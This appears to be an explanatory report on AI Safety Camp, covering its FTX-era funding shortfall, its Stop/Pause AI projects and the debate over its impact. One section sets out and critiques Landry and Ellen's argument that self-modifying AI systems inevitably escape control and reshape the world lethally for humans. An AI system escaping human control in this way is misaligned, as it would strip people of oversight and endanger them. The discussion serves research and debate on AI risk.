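# AI Safety Camp, 2023 to 2025: funding shortfalls and projects to restrain AI development

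## What AI Safety Camp is and how it ran out of money in 2023

AI Safety Camp is a mostly online research program for people who want to try working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Participants join a team of around five, work on one project for about three months alongside a job or a degree, and then present their results. The program began in 2018 and has run once or twice in most years since. Between 2022 and 2025, it lost most of its institutional funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and one of its two coordinators, Remmelt Ellen, opened it to projects meant to stop, pause or legally restrict AI development.

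### Who joins, and what they get from it

AI Safety Camp's call for its 2023 edition asked every team member for at least ten hours a week. For the edition that began in January 2024, AI Safety Camp (2023) asked for five and let individual projects ask for more. The hours include a weekly team call. Projects in that edition looked for people who could code or do interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), as well as lawyers, marketers and photographers.

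Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher, interviewed a sample of participants and mentors for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022). He found few beginners. Most participants had spent a year or more thinking about technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and had good machine learning skills but little research experience. They each put in roughly a hundred hours. They often valued what they learned about themselves, and Steiner attributed 35% of the camp's value to testing whether the work suits participants, 30% to showing ability to future employers and only 15% to the research. Some people left having decided against alignment research, which he counted as a success. The percentages are one person's impressions, though Ellen replied that they matched his own for the first five editions. One less typical participant, who commented under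 Steiner's post, was a 61-year-old novelist who had joined to help design a tabletop role-playing game about alignment.

### Origins and early record

Linda Linsefors started AI Safety Camp because she wanted to work alongside other AI safety researchers. In November 2017 she looked for them at a London conference on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. According to *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), by Ellen and Linsefors, she left with a vague plan, after talking to people there, to rent a venue and invite people to do research. She met Ellen while couchsurfing, others joined through a Facebook group, and the core team formed within a week. In April 2018, five teams spent ten days in Gran Canaria, at a total cost of €11,572.

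In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Ellen has since called himself "at best a co-founder" and credited Linsefors as the initiator. He helped organise every edition up to the ninth except the second, which he advised. Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics, returned as an organiser for edition 8.

In AI Safety Camp's funding case for a tenth edition, the two of them counted 8 editions, 74 teams and 251 participants by December 2023. The camp's statistics for each edition also add up to 74 teams, with 242 people, or 256 including the fourteen project leaders of edition 8, so the published total for participants is about right.

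| Edition | When | Where | Team members who joined | Teams | Who chose the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 | participants |
| 2 | October 2018 | near Prague | 27 | 10 | participants |
| 3 | April–May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 | participants |
| 4 | May 2020 | online | 24 | 6 | participants |
| 5 | January–May 2021 | online | 22 | 12 | participants |
| 6 | January–June 2022 | online | 45 | 13 | mentors |
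| 7 | October 2022 | near Prague | 11 | 3 | invited researchers |
| 8 | March–June 2023 | online | 65 | 16 | research leads |
| 9 | January–April 2024 | online | 122 | 26 | research leads |

The organisers also listed $613,000 in grants that camp projects had later won. The largest was $170,000, for work from edition 7 on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inherently unsafe. A project on modularity from edition 6 won $125,000. The organisers traced Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab to conversations at the camp. Alumni had also co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The list is respectable for such a cheap program, but it cannot show what the same people would have done without the camp.

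### The research-lead format

The organisers repeatedly changed who chose the research. In Gran Canaria, participants proposed topics and grouped themselves around the popular ones. That left accepted applicants unsure whether they would find a team, and the senior researchers whom the organisers asked for advice were slow to answer. For edition 6, mentors picked the problems and applicants chose among them. Ellen reported that about three mentors were a little negative about the experience and three others were positive. Edition 8 introduced research leads, who propose a project and work on it with their team. In edition 9, the leads also began choosing their teammates.

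In September 2023, AI Safety Camp invited people with some research experience to propose and lead projects for its ninth edition. A year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety program was enough. The idea did not have to be original, but applicants had to understand it and know why they wanted to pursue it. Everyone who applied by 6 October got comments on their written plan and at least one call with the camp's team, and had until 3 November to improve the plan before the organisers judged it. The organisers then published the accepted plans, and prospective team members had until 1 December to apply, each with a favourite project in mind. The research leads read those applications, held interviews in December and picked their teams. After an opening weekend in mid-January, each team met weekly, and one member served as coordinator, scheduling meetings and checking on tasks. The teams gave their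 final presentations over four days in late April, and some kept working together afterwards.

This arrangement saves much staff time. Sorting team applications had been the most laborious part of running the camp, and reviewers often could not tell whether an applicant had the skills a project needed. Project leads can usually tell, and they have a strong reason to choose well. Most of the remaining staff work comes before the camp starts, when staff give individual feedback on every proposal. In AI Safety Camp's report on the end of edition 9 (2024), Linsefors described this feedback as the biggest bottleneck.

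The format also does without famous mentors. When a critic compared the camp with MATS, a selective full-time program that pairs participants with established researchers, Linsefors replied that such researchers are scarce, so a program that relies on them cannot grow much. The camp takes open applications from little-known project leads, who give their time in exchange for help with their own project. She argued that planning and leading one project is much easier than mentoring someone in general, and that a written plan and the lead's own work make up for much of the inexperience. Steiner's interviews lend her some support, since participants in earlier editions had got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom lacked the time. But the format depends heavily on the leads' ideas, and doubts about those ideas were one reason a grantmaker turned the camp down.

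### The funders, and the money from FTX

Three funders had supplied most of the camp's money. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the amounts received by July 2022:

- $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund
- $180,000 from EA Funds
- $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)

The EA Funds money came from its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), over four grant rounds between 2019 and 2021. The LTFF makes many fairly small grants. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 327 of them in sixteen months, worth about $12 million. SFF organises grant recommendations, mainly for the donor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains that its process generally favours projects that at least one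 recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender likes. This helps a program that divides opinion. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in this period, is not on the list.

The Future Fund was the biggest and newest of the three. It launched in February 2022 as part of the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, and within five months it accounted for nearly half of everything on the list. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to return what they had before a court could order them to.

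They were worried about clawback claims. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, lawyers for its estate can try to recover money it paid out beforehand, so that all its creditors get a share. They usually target payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. The estate can also go back two years if it argues that the company was moving money out of its creditors' reach, even if the recipients knew of nothing wrong. If the camp had its grant by July 2022, the money fell outside the 90-day window, which opened in August, but well inside the two-year window.

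The camp froze $255,000 to cover possible claims, so the organisers did not pay the stipends they had committed to for edition 7, the small retreat near Prague in October 2022. In January 2023 they told applicants for edition 8 that they could not promise stipends either, because "a confirmed grant fell through".

Other grantees, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also set their FTX money aside. ARC returned its money in 2024, after deducting its legal and administrative expenses. Unlike the camp, ARC had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It had also spent little of the grant, and *Funding from FTX* called the decision straightforward in ARC's case for these two reasons.

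It is unclear what became of the $255,000. The estate's lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court and judged the smallest grants not worth pursuing, according to *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), a forum post on the findings of a court-appointed examiner. The deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* (2025), though a grantee in New Zealand noted in the comments that other countries may have longer time limits. Ellen wrote in 2024, without naming the source, that he and Linsefors had found funds for back pay and for the next edition's salaries. That December, in AI Safety Camp's funding case for edition 11, the organisers conservatively estimated the surplus from past camps at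 $21,000. By then, the frozen money had gone to the estate, been spent on salaries, or been kept separate from the budget.

### 2023: no salaries, and the largest edition so far

In June 2023 the camp froze a year's salary for three staff. The organisers budgeted $7,000 a month per person, or $252,000 a year for all three, so the frozen salaries and the frozen FTX grant are very probably the same money. The camp had little else to cut, because edition 8 had cost $683 to run apart from stipends and pay.

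The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run one more edition as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but SFF had earmarked it for participants' stipends. Assuming about 60 people would take part, they offered $1,000 to each team member and $1,500 to each research lead who wanted it. They warned that they could not pay for software or cloud computing.

Linsefors explained in the LessWrong discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* why the camp could not keep relying on volunteers. She could come back and organise another camp if it paid her enough to live frugally for the rest of the year. Otherwise, she would need a different main income and could not promise to be available. A replacement would need organising skill and knowledge of AI safety, and most people with both were busy.

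Edition 9 was nevertheless the largest the camp had held. The organisers advertised 29 projects. Ellen coordinated 4 in a new area for restricting AI development, and Linsefors was responsible for the other 25, listed under "everything else". Those 25 included a lot of interpretability work, tests of situational awareness in language models, and a plan to organise an online conference. Five projects were cancelled and two were each split in two, leaving the 26 that the organisers reported in January 2024.

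Linsefors and Ellen published different head counts, reporting 130 participants in January and 159 in April. Their statistics show that 240 people applied to join teams, 156 were accepted, 122 joined and 108 remained at the end. Adding the 24 research leads to the 122 gives 146, and four late applicants who found a place may bring that to 150. The published totals probably differ in whether they include leads, latecomers and people who dropped out early. By any of these counts, two unpaid organisers handled about twice as many people as three had the year before.

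Average satisfaction on the feedback forms rose from 3.88 out of 5 in edition 8 to 4.05, and willingness to recommend the camp rose from 7.56 out of 10 to 8.30. Only 44 people filled in the form, and those who had left early were presumably the least likely to do so. Stipends for the larger turnout came to $93,600, and when the edition ended in April 2024, Linsefors wrote that the stipend fund was empty or very close to it.

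## The projects to stop or restrict AI development

Ellen believes it is impossible to make a fully autonomous general AI safe, while Linsefors thinks it is probably possible, given more time. They still worked well together, and in 2023 they divided the camp's projects into two areas so that each could choose projects without first persuading the other.

### Two areas with separate coordinators

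Linsefors later wrote that these different beliefs were why "the last AISC", almost certainly edition 9 rather than edition 8, had two streams. For edition 8, AI Safety Camp listed Ellen's project on the "uncontrollable dynamics of AGI" together with a technical one on keeping AI systems from over-optimising. In its autumn 2023 call for edition 9, AI Safety Camp told prospective research leads that "This round, we split work into two areas". It named the areas "To not build uncontrollable AI" and "Everything else". Ellen recalled an earlier name, the "AI non-safety" stream, from his dealings with a grantmaker who took little interest in it, so the idea may be somewhat older than the call.

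By April 2024, Linsefors was writing of "stop/pause AI projects" in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, and edition 10 used the heading "Stop/Pause AI". The new name was easier to agree with because it describes only a policy, which people can support without accepting the old name's claim about what AI is like.

Any organiser may accept a project alone, and the others then support it as organisers whether or not they like it. Ellen, Linsefors and Robert Kralisch, who joined them for edition 10, all agreed to this because they thought the variety was worth it. Ellen handles only logistics for projects outside his own area. Linsefors said in the winter of 2024–25 that he had not yet accepted a project she would have rejected.

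Linsefors deliberately set a low bar for projects. She wanted a reasonable plan, a theory of how the project could reduce the risk under some consistent set of assumptions, and no large danger of doing harm. She suspected that the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, and she did not trust organisers to recognise it in advance. Chris Leong, who led a project in edition 10, thought this asked too much of newcomers, who cannot easily tell promising directions from poor ones. He wanted the camp to insist on a strong theory of impact. Linsefors replied that it already required a theory that made sense.

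For edition 9, the organisers rejected a third of the proposals for Ellen's area and a fifth of the rest, according to AI Safety Camp's funding case from December 2023. If the advertised projects were the accepted ones, Ellen turned down about two proposals out of six and Linsefors about six out of 31. Numbers this small are only weak evidence that Ellen was stricter. The organisers admitted that, as volunteers, they had settled for less scrutiny than they wanted. In a later call, AI Safety Camp asked more of people who wanted to lead projects against harmful AI development, requiring them to have overseen similar work or to have a solid plan to recruit teammates who had. Someone who wanted to help tech workers bargain collectively, for example, needed experience of doing that.

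### The argument that control is impossible

Forrest Landry devised the argument behind Ellen's position, and Ellen has spent years explaining and defending it. It concerns AI machinery that learns, modifies itself, produces more of itself and no longer depends on human workers. Ellen considers such a system safe only if something constrains its potential for harm in the environment where it operates. The argument runs roughly as follows.

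1. A more intelligent system, in the sense of one that can transform more patterns in data, needs more components to process information.
2. Those components can interact with one another and with the outside world, and the possible interactions grow faster than the number of components.
3. The system's capacity to monitor and correct its own effects therefore falls further and further behind.
4. Some of the uncorrected effects happen to help components survive or get copied. Components with such effects become more common, much as in biological evolution.
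5. Over time, the machinery changes its environment to suit its own continued existence, and those changes are deadly to humans.

Counting pairs illustrates the second step. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. The number of larger groups grows even faster.

This falls well short of establishing the third step, however. A controller does not have to follow every possible interaction if most are harmless or if the design prevents most of them. Computer chips contain billions of transistors, and engineers keep them reliable largely by limiting which parts can affect which. Ellen would presumably answer that a learning system operating in the world has no such clear boundaries, since he stresses that harm comes from a system's contact with surroundings more complex than itself. That may be right, but the argument still needs to show that the dangerous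 interactions cannot be isolated or summarised, which their number alone does not establish.

Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus of edition 6 who later did interpretability research at Apollo Research, raised a related objection in a shared document where he, Ellen and Landry debated the question. He argued that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any of its downstream effects that evolution could act on. Ellen replied that many people in the field believe this, but that he had kept examining their reasons after Bushnaq left the discussion and found them unsound. Ellen argued that adding intelligence makes the problem worse because the extra components widen the gap.

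The two disagree about whether the work of control has to grow with everything a system could do, or only with the much smaller set of things that matter. If Bushnaq is right, alignment is possible in principle, but people would still have to make sure that a superintelligence's goals are good, because one that can prevent its own drift will keep whatever goals it has.

Their exchange ended without agreement. Bushnaq said that Ellen had engaged energetically and in good faith, but that neither he nor Quintin Pope, another critic of the argument, could get their objection across. Bushnaq stopped because continuing felt pointless. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for two of its funders, said that he could not make sense of Ellen's arguments at all. He also thought that Ellen stated mistaken claims with great confidence and reacted badly to people who had already spent many hours explaining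 the mistakes. Ellen objected that Habryka was judging him without naming specific errors, and said he would be interested in Habryka's response once a core part of the argument was expressed mathematically.

Linsefors likes Ellen and had ample opportunity to hear him out, but she wrote in 2024 that his reasons were complicated and that she was still trying to understand them. She thought this mattered little for the camp.

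### The attempt to put it into mathematics

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had written with Landry before, took on formalising Landry's "hashiness model", a toy model meant to show that the possible interactions exceed the capacity for control and that the gap widens over time. Ellen reported in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* (2024) that the work had received $305,000 in grants from SFF, first $170,000 and then $135,000. That is more than a fifth of the $1.4 million in later grants that the organisers traced to camp projects. Only a project on policy for high-risk AI, from edition 8, raised more.

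Part of the work took place at the tenth edition of AI Safety Camp, which invited participants to construct a proof that AGI is "uncontainable", or to help Sandberg find suitable proof methods and check the mathematics. The plan was to spend a day together at a whiteboard in Oxford or Stockholm and then draft one or more papers. Two recruits joined Ellen, Landry and Sandberg.

The project produced much less than a proof. In its account of edition 10, AI Safety Camp calls it "a first, exploratory step" towards finding out which parameters matter for controlling an agent and how quickly the necessary resources grow. The team asked whether to expect linear growth, exponential growth or abrupt jumps, and the whole argument depends on the answer. If the resources needed for control grow only in proportion to the system's size, a bigger system can supply them itself, and the third step fails. Ellen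 had been treating the answer as settled while his own team was still working out how to ask the question. Such early work is respectable, but it gives an outsider little reason to accept the conclusion yet.

### Safety-washing, and the weaker case for slowing down

Ellen's other main worry, which does not depend on any theorem, is that safety research can help AI companies avoid accountability by making dangerous systems look safe. He calls this "safety-washing". A company that can point to a safety technique has less reason to limit what it builds, and governments have less reason to force it to. He was especially concerned about projects that assume large models are easy to make safe, because alumni might promote their solutions or sell them to companies.

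He pointed to OpenAI as evidence. Some alignment researchers there had publicly expressed confidence that they could make AGI safe, and others had developed what he considered shallow techniques that made its products easier to sell. Open Philanthropy had given the company $30 million, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, had advised engineers to work there. These examples make it plausible that safety work has helped AI companies grow. But the worry depends on how much slower the companies would have grown without that work, which the examples don't establish.

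Ellen applied the same reasoning to the camp, telling potential donors that some alumni had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind and that this was a reason not to donate. In AI Safety Camp's 2023 funding case, he and Linsefors said that they now considered positions at OpenAI net negative and were seriously concerned about positions at other companies building AGI. They knew of one alum with a job at OpenAI, one with a job at DeepMind, two who had been interns at DeepMind, and one with a contract with Anthropic. They continued to list these positions as part of the camp's track record, with the warning underneath.

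Linsefors had a simpler argument for restraint. Alignment did not seem to her to be on track to be solved in time, so AI development had to slow down, and she thought too few people were saying so. She suggested listing the Stop/Pause AI projects first on the camp's website to give them extra attention. Unlike Ellen, she thought people should also keep working on technical alignment, but she agreed with him that much of the AI safety community was far too friendly with the leading companies.

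Ellen used this weaker case when it suited his audience. Austin Chen, a small donor to edition 11, disliked the polarisation that talk of stopping or pausing brings, and said he might even prefer AGI to come sooner. Ellen answered that buying time is good even for someone who expects alignment researchers to succeed eventually, and that restraint need not divide people if those researchers accept that it is necessary. Buying time seems to me the better argument for most of the area's projects, because it requires only doubt about whether alignment will be ready in time.

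Ellen's choice of allies reflects his loss of faith in persuasion. In 2023, while raising money for lawsuits against AI companies, he wrote that he had held more than a hundred conversations with people in effective altruism and neighbouring circles, and that they had carried on as before. He thought people who had built careers in alignment would understandably be slow to change course. Lawsuits appealed to him because they deal with concrete harms and existing law, so the parties do not have to share a philosophy. By August 2024 he was urging an alliance with artists, privacy advocates, workers, consumer organisations and environmentalists, all of whom had their own reasons to restrain AI companies. This helps explain many of the projects he accepted.

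### How many projects there were

In December 2023, the organisers hoped to increase the number of projects to restrict AI development from 4 to 15 in the next edition. The number grew more slowly than that at first, then fairly suddenly.

| Edition | Stop/Pause AI projects | All projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (2024) | 4 | 29 advertised | 14% |
| 10 (2025) | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| 11 (2026) | 10 | 29 accepted | 34% |

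The figure for edition 9 matches the list that Nicky Pochinkov, one of that edition's research leads, compiled in *AISC 2024* (2023). For edition 10, AI Safety Camp listed five projects under Stop/Pause AI, but two still needed a leader, and the camp later reported results from only three. The camp filed the work on Landry's model under evaluating risks, and including it would bring the share to 19%.

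AI Safety Camp said on a fundraising page that Ellen's projects were doubling to 10 for edition 11, that Kralisch had accepted 19 of 31 other proposals, and that two donors had given $15,000 specifically for Stop/Pause projects. Its *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects, so the share would be 37% if all ten were among them. The published list opens with ten projects on campaigning, corporate accountability or governance, but only three of those are directly about a ban, a pause or a cap on AI development. Others deal with emotional dependence on chatbots or a shared protocol for governing AI agents. The area doubled partly by including work that many people would call AI governance.

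### What the projects did

The four projects of edition 9 had little in common. Igor Krawczuk wanted to replace lists of forbidden behaviour for language models with a precise statement of the conditions under which a product may operate. Safety engineers call this an operational design domain. Brian Penny was building *Luddite Pro*, a news website about AI and its harms, with tutorials on tools that artists use to protect their images.

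Ellen led a project for lawyers and coders on what he called "data laundering". He reasoned that if courts stopped companies from using copyrighted work, they would also pause the training and release of large models. The lawyers would file takedown requests and do preparatory work for a lawsuit in the EU, while the coders would improve a tool for checking whether a creator's work is in a training dataset.

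This appears to be the project that Marcel Mir joined straight after a law degree, and by his account it became less combative. The EU's AI Act requires some transparency about training data so that copyright holders can protect their rights, and the team designed a simple technical way to comply. Mir adapted it to European copyright and privacy law. The team submitted the proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office in the summer of 2024 and attracted interest from artists' organisations. It then kept making its case to people drafting the Code of Practice that accompanies the law. SFF gave the work a $10,000 speculation grant. The project did not pause any company's training, but it got further than most three-month volunteer projects do. Mir was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and he credited the camp with getting him into AI governance.

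Tristan Williams proposed to study whether organised messages from constituents change what members of the US Congress do. His proposal, *Assessing the Potential of Congressional Messaging Campaigns for AIS* (2023), promised at least a research report, then a strategy for messages about AI, and a campaign if time allowed. The team published a report on whether contacting legislators influences policy. Williams said that two teammates had gone from being interested in AI safety to making it their focus, and that at least one of them called the project a significant part of that step, though he did not claim to know what they would have done otherwise.

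In edition 10, the emphasis moved to building movements. Chris Gerrby's *Growing PauseAI* set out to write an official growth strategy for PauseAI, a grassroots organisation that wants a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems. His team of five would study how other movements had grown quickly, compare their tactics with PauseAI's, and recommend ways to gain active members within six to twelve months. In its one-sentence summary of the result, AI Safety Camp reports that the project explored several ways to scale the movement, but not whether PauseAI adopted the strategy or gained members from it. One team member, Manuela García Toro, later led the edition 11 project on the psychological risks of chatbots.

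A project for Stop AI, a nonviolent group that demands a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, aimed to reach a million people a week with short video advertisements. In them, experts, nurses, teachers and construction workers would explain why AI must stop, and each video would link to a regular call where viewers could sign up to protest or donate. The team made videos and tweets, handed out flyers several days a week for three months, and talked to thousands of people in San Francisco. The camp's summary gives no audience figures for the videos, so it is unclear whether they reached a million people a week.

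Stop AI returned in edition 11 to recruit local organisers. Its project description compares permanent control of a superintelligence to perpetual motion, and states that research has found such control to be beyond theoretical limits. Stop AI was therefore using the camp's unfinished mathematical work to recruit. The description also makes a more modest claim, that no experiment done beforehand could show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever, which would have been enough to argue for great caution.

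Ananthi Al Ramiah's edition 11 project on mass movements took the possibility of failure more seriously. Critics such as Anton Leicht had warned that a popular AI safety movement could look like a front for its funders, fall under the control of powerful interests or make incoherent demands. Her team planned to study earlier campaigns over technology, including those for car safety and net neutrality, to learn when public pressure works. They would then run survey experiments to find messages that raise demand for responsible AI without making the speaker less credible, and combine the findings from both in a practical guide. The project focused more on how organisations deploy AI, where most present harms arise, than on halting its development. Erik Leklem, a team member with a career in US national security, wrote on AI Safety Camp's next fundraising page that the camp had been a big part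 of his move from government to AI safety.

The legal work continued in edition 10, when Mir led a team that developed a course on gaps in the law around AI. Its premise was that companies will be less reckless if it is clear who pays for the damage. Two other plans from that edition left no reported results. One was a study of how PauseAI should lobby governments outside the United States and talk to the public. The other, *Building the Pause Button*, was to be a white paper on how governments could halt training runs larger than GPT-4's by controlling choke points in the supply of AI chips. It was one of the two projects that had been looking for a lead. In edition 11, Joel Christoph's project also dealt with limiting large training runs. It simulates a market in permits for them and tests what happens when companies can misreport their computing and auditors catch only some of those that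 do.

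## The appeal of winter 2023–24 and the dispute over the camp's value

In December 2023, a month before edition 9 began, Linsefors and Ellen asked the public to fund a tenth. They were running the ninth as volunteers and could not afford to do that again. Their appeal started an argument over whether the camp deserved the money, involving alumni, critics and a grantmaker who had turned the camp down.

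### Two budgets and a $28,000 threshold

AI Safety Camp's funding case offered donors two versions of the next edition.

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Software | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Organisers' pay | $56,000 (two people, four months) | $126,000 (three people, six months) |
| Stipends | none | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

In the budget version, the organisers would get the projects started but give the teams no continuing support, and would have no time to evaluate or improve the program. The normal version would add a third organiser, more paid hours, and stipends for about 40 research leads and 125 team members. Nearly three quarters of the extra money would go to participants.

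The organisers partly blamed themselves for the shortage. There were fewer funders than before, but the organisers had also spent little time networking or explaining their views to the funders that remained.

On 24 January 2024 the organisers published a blunter appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. By then a private donor had given €5,000, and five other people had offered a total of $7,000 on Manifund, a website that returns donations if a project misses its minimum. The minimum was $28,000, so the camp needed another $21,000 to keep the $7,000. At the organisers' usual rate, $28,000 would pay two people for two months. AI Safety Camp said this might be enough to get research leads started, after which the leads would have to manage alone. The organisers expected the program to end if they raised less.

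The appeal also cited a preliminary finding that the camp produces one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it receives.

### How Arb Research reached its estimate

The finding came from Arb Research, a consultancy. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, by Holton and Yagudin, disclosed that the camp's organisers had commissioned the work. Ellen later said the price was $10,000.

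Holton and Yagudin began with a simple model that treats a field's output as the product of four things: the number of researchers, their effort, their productivity, and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit. A short camp probably does little for the other three in the long run, so they tried to count the people who became researchers because of the camp.

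They surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of all alumni. People with strong feelings are most likely to answer such a survey, so they also looked up the careers of 101 participants from editions 4 to 6, which were all online. They narrowed this group down in two steps.

1. They looked for people with no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, leaving out the camp project itself and any follow-up to it. They found 21 people, or 20.8%.
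2. They removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers after the camp.

In the survey, 4 of the 24 called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and 8 more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer the survey, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton, who led the investigation, estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

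The definition misses people who went into policy or engineering and never published, and it counts people who would have published anyway. The sample is also small, so even if Holton judged all eight cases correctly, the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 4% and 15%.

Arb estimated the cost using the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 and an assumed 100 participants a year, which would produce 5 to 10 new researchers.

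| Yearly budget | Cost each with 5 new researchers | Cost each with 10 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 leaves out the best and worst cases because it pairs a cheap camp with a low success rate and an expensive camp with a high one. That is reasonable if spending more makes the camp better, but Arb had no evidence on whether it does. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000, and at the survey's lowest success rate of 1.6%, the cost would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. None of these figures includes the participants' time. If each participant puts in the hundred hours that Steiner reported, a camp of 100 people uses about five working years of unpaid or barely paid labour.

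### Whether a new researcher is worth the money

Arb compared these costs with grants from the LTFF, which paid an average of $53,000 a year to people building their skills and about $80,000 a year to a working researcher. Holton and Yagudin then asked whether a funder should pay an existing researcher for a year or create a new one for about $40,000. They did not explain why this figure is higher than their middle estimates.

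Their answer depends on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a university, company or government does, the original funder gets all the later work for free. If the same funder has to keep paying, the new researcher adds value only to the extent that their project is better than whatever the money would otherwise have supported. If the field is short of money rather than people, extra researchers add nothing. Holton guessed that funding new researchers was the better use of money, but called for more work on whether the field was short of money or people.

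Commenting on Arb Research's post, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the choice was a false one, because good independent researchers have to be trained before anyone can fund them. He believed that training and mentorship were scarcer than money. Linsefors was less sure, but pointed out that if Kidd was right, both programs should get more funding. A year later, AI Safety Camp told donors on its fundraising page that the field's bottlenecks had moved to organisational management and money for salaries, which weakens Arb's argument for the camp.

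Holton's estimate in the same comments depended heavily on its assumptions. He first assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of useful work, which gives 333 research years per million dollars. Joel Becker objected that the model Holton was borrowing from discounts future work by 20% a year and gives research engineers only a tenth of the weight of scientists. The discount reduces ten years of work to about four and a half. Holton then assumed that half the recruits become scientists, ignored the rest, and got about 75 research years per million dollars. He added that a three-year delay before recruits start work would halve the number again.

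### Conflicts of interest, and the missing second report

Arb had grown out of the camp, its client, and both its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni. The assessment presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp had produced. Ellen said that Leech had deliberately stood back and put Holton, who had no connection to the camp, in charge. Both directors and both organisers could comment on the draft. Ellen accepted that these were reasons to treat the report with some scepticism. When Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, complained that it was not independent, Linsefors pointed to two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned: Steiner's set of interviews and a survey by Daniel Filan in which the camp had the highest average rating for usefulness.

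The age of the evidence matters more for anyone deciding whether to fund edition 10. Jan Kulveit thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as a single program. Holton answered that this was why he relied mainly on editions 4 to 6, and Leech agreed that the results probably did not generalise beyond the online camps. But those three editions came before the research-lead format, so Arb evaluated a version of the program that the organisers had since replaced.

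Linsefors expected a second report from Arb, which she had asked to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them. According to the funding case, the evaluation would compare online and in-person camps. Arb does not appear to have published the second report.

### Kwa's criticisms and the replies

Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason, and he asked whether anyone had written the case against it. He then argued much of that case himself in the discussion under AI Safety Camp's January appeal.

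He first argued that MATS had improved steadily and was now more prestigious, so he expected the best applicants to go there or straight to residencies at AI companies. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said this was deliberate. In her view, someone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that selective programs never turn away anyone worth training. She suspected that the first belief was wrong and thought the second was absurd, since some people attend the camp and get into MATS later. The camp also takes people who cannot leave a job or a degree.

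Kidd's account of MATS supports her on this. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and rejected many proficient researchers and engineers. It also mostly tries to speed up the progress of people who might enter the field anyway, whereas Arb had credited the camp with bringing in people who otherwise would not have entered.

Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in edition 6 and later co-founded Apollo Research, said that MATS had done more for him but that the camp was probably about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took him to mean the cost per participant. She estimated $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed about $50,000 for MATS, which makes the camp between 17 and 83 times cheaper. The lower cost per participant does not show that the camp produces researchers more cheaply, because MATS gives each person far more time and help. Holton came to see MATS as a next step for many of the camp's participants,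 so comparing the two programs' cost per researcher would be misleading.

Kwa next complained about the lack of recent papers. Only two on the camp's list dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers, so the yearly rate had hardly fallen. That is true, but the camp had grown. Editions 1 to 5 had 121 team members in total, and so did editions 6 to 8, so output per person probably dropped, although the later teams had much less time to publish. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value lies in what people learn, and that alumni such as Hobbhahn had published plenty of work that was not on the list. Kwa then updated his comment with a link to her reply.

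He also objected to judging the camp by the number of new researchers it produced. A few researchers do most of the valuable work in a field, so ten new ones could be worth a great deal or very little depending on who they are. Arb had not tried to measure the quality of anyone's research. Linsefors and Bushnaq both thought the objection was fair. Linsefors said it would count heavily against the camp if it had no very successful alumni, but she could not tell how many of the successful ones would have succeeded without it.

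The alumni are the best available evidence on this. Bushnaq, the private donor who had given €5,000, thought there was a good chance that he would never have entered the field without edition 6. The research he began there was continuing at Apollo, where the organisers eventually counted six alumni. Jacques Thibodeau, another alumnus, had gone from the camp to MATS and then to independent research. Both liked the camp enough to defend it in public, and nobody can know what they would have done without it. But if a few people account for most of the value, the camp needs to have changed only a few careers like Bushnaq's to be worth its cost.

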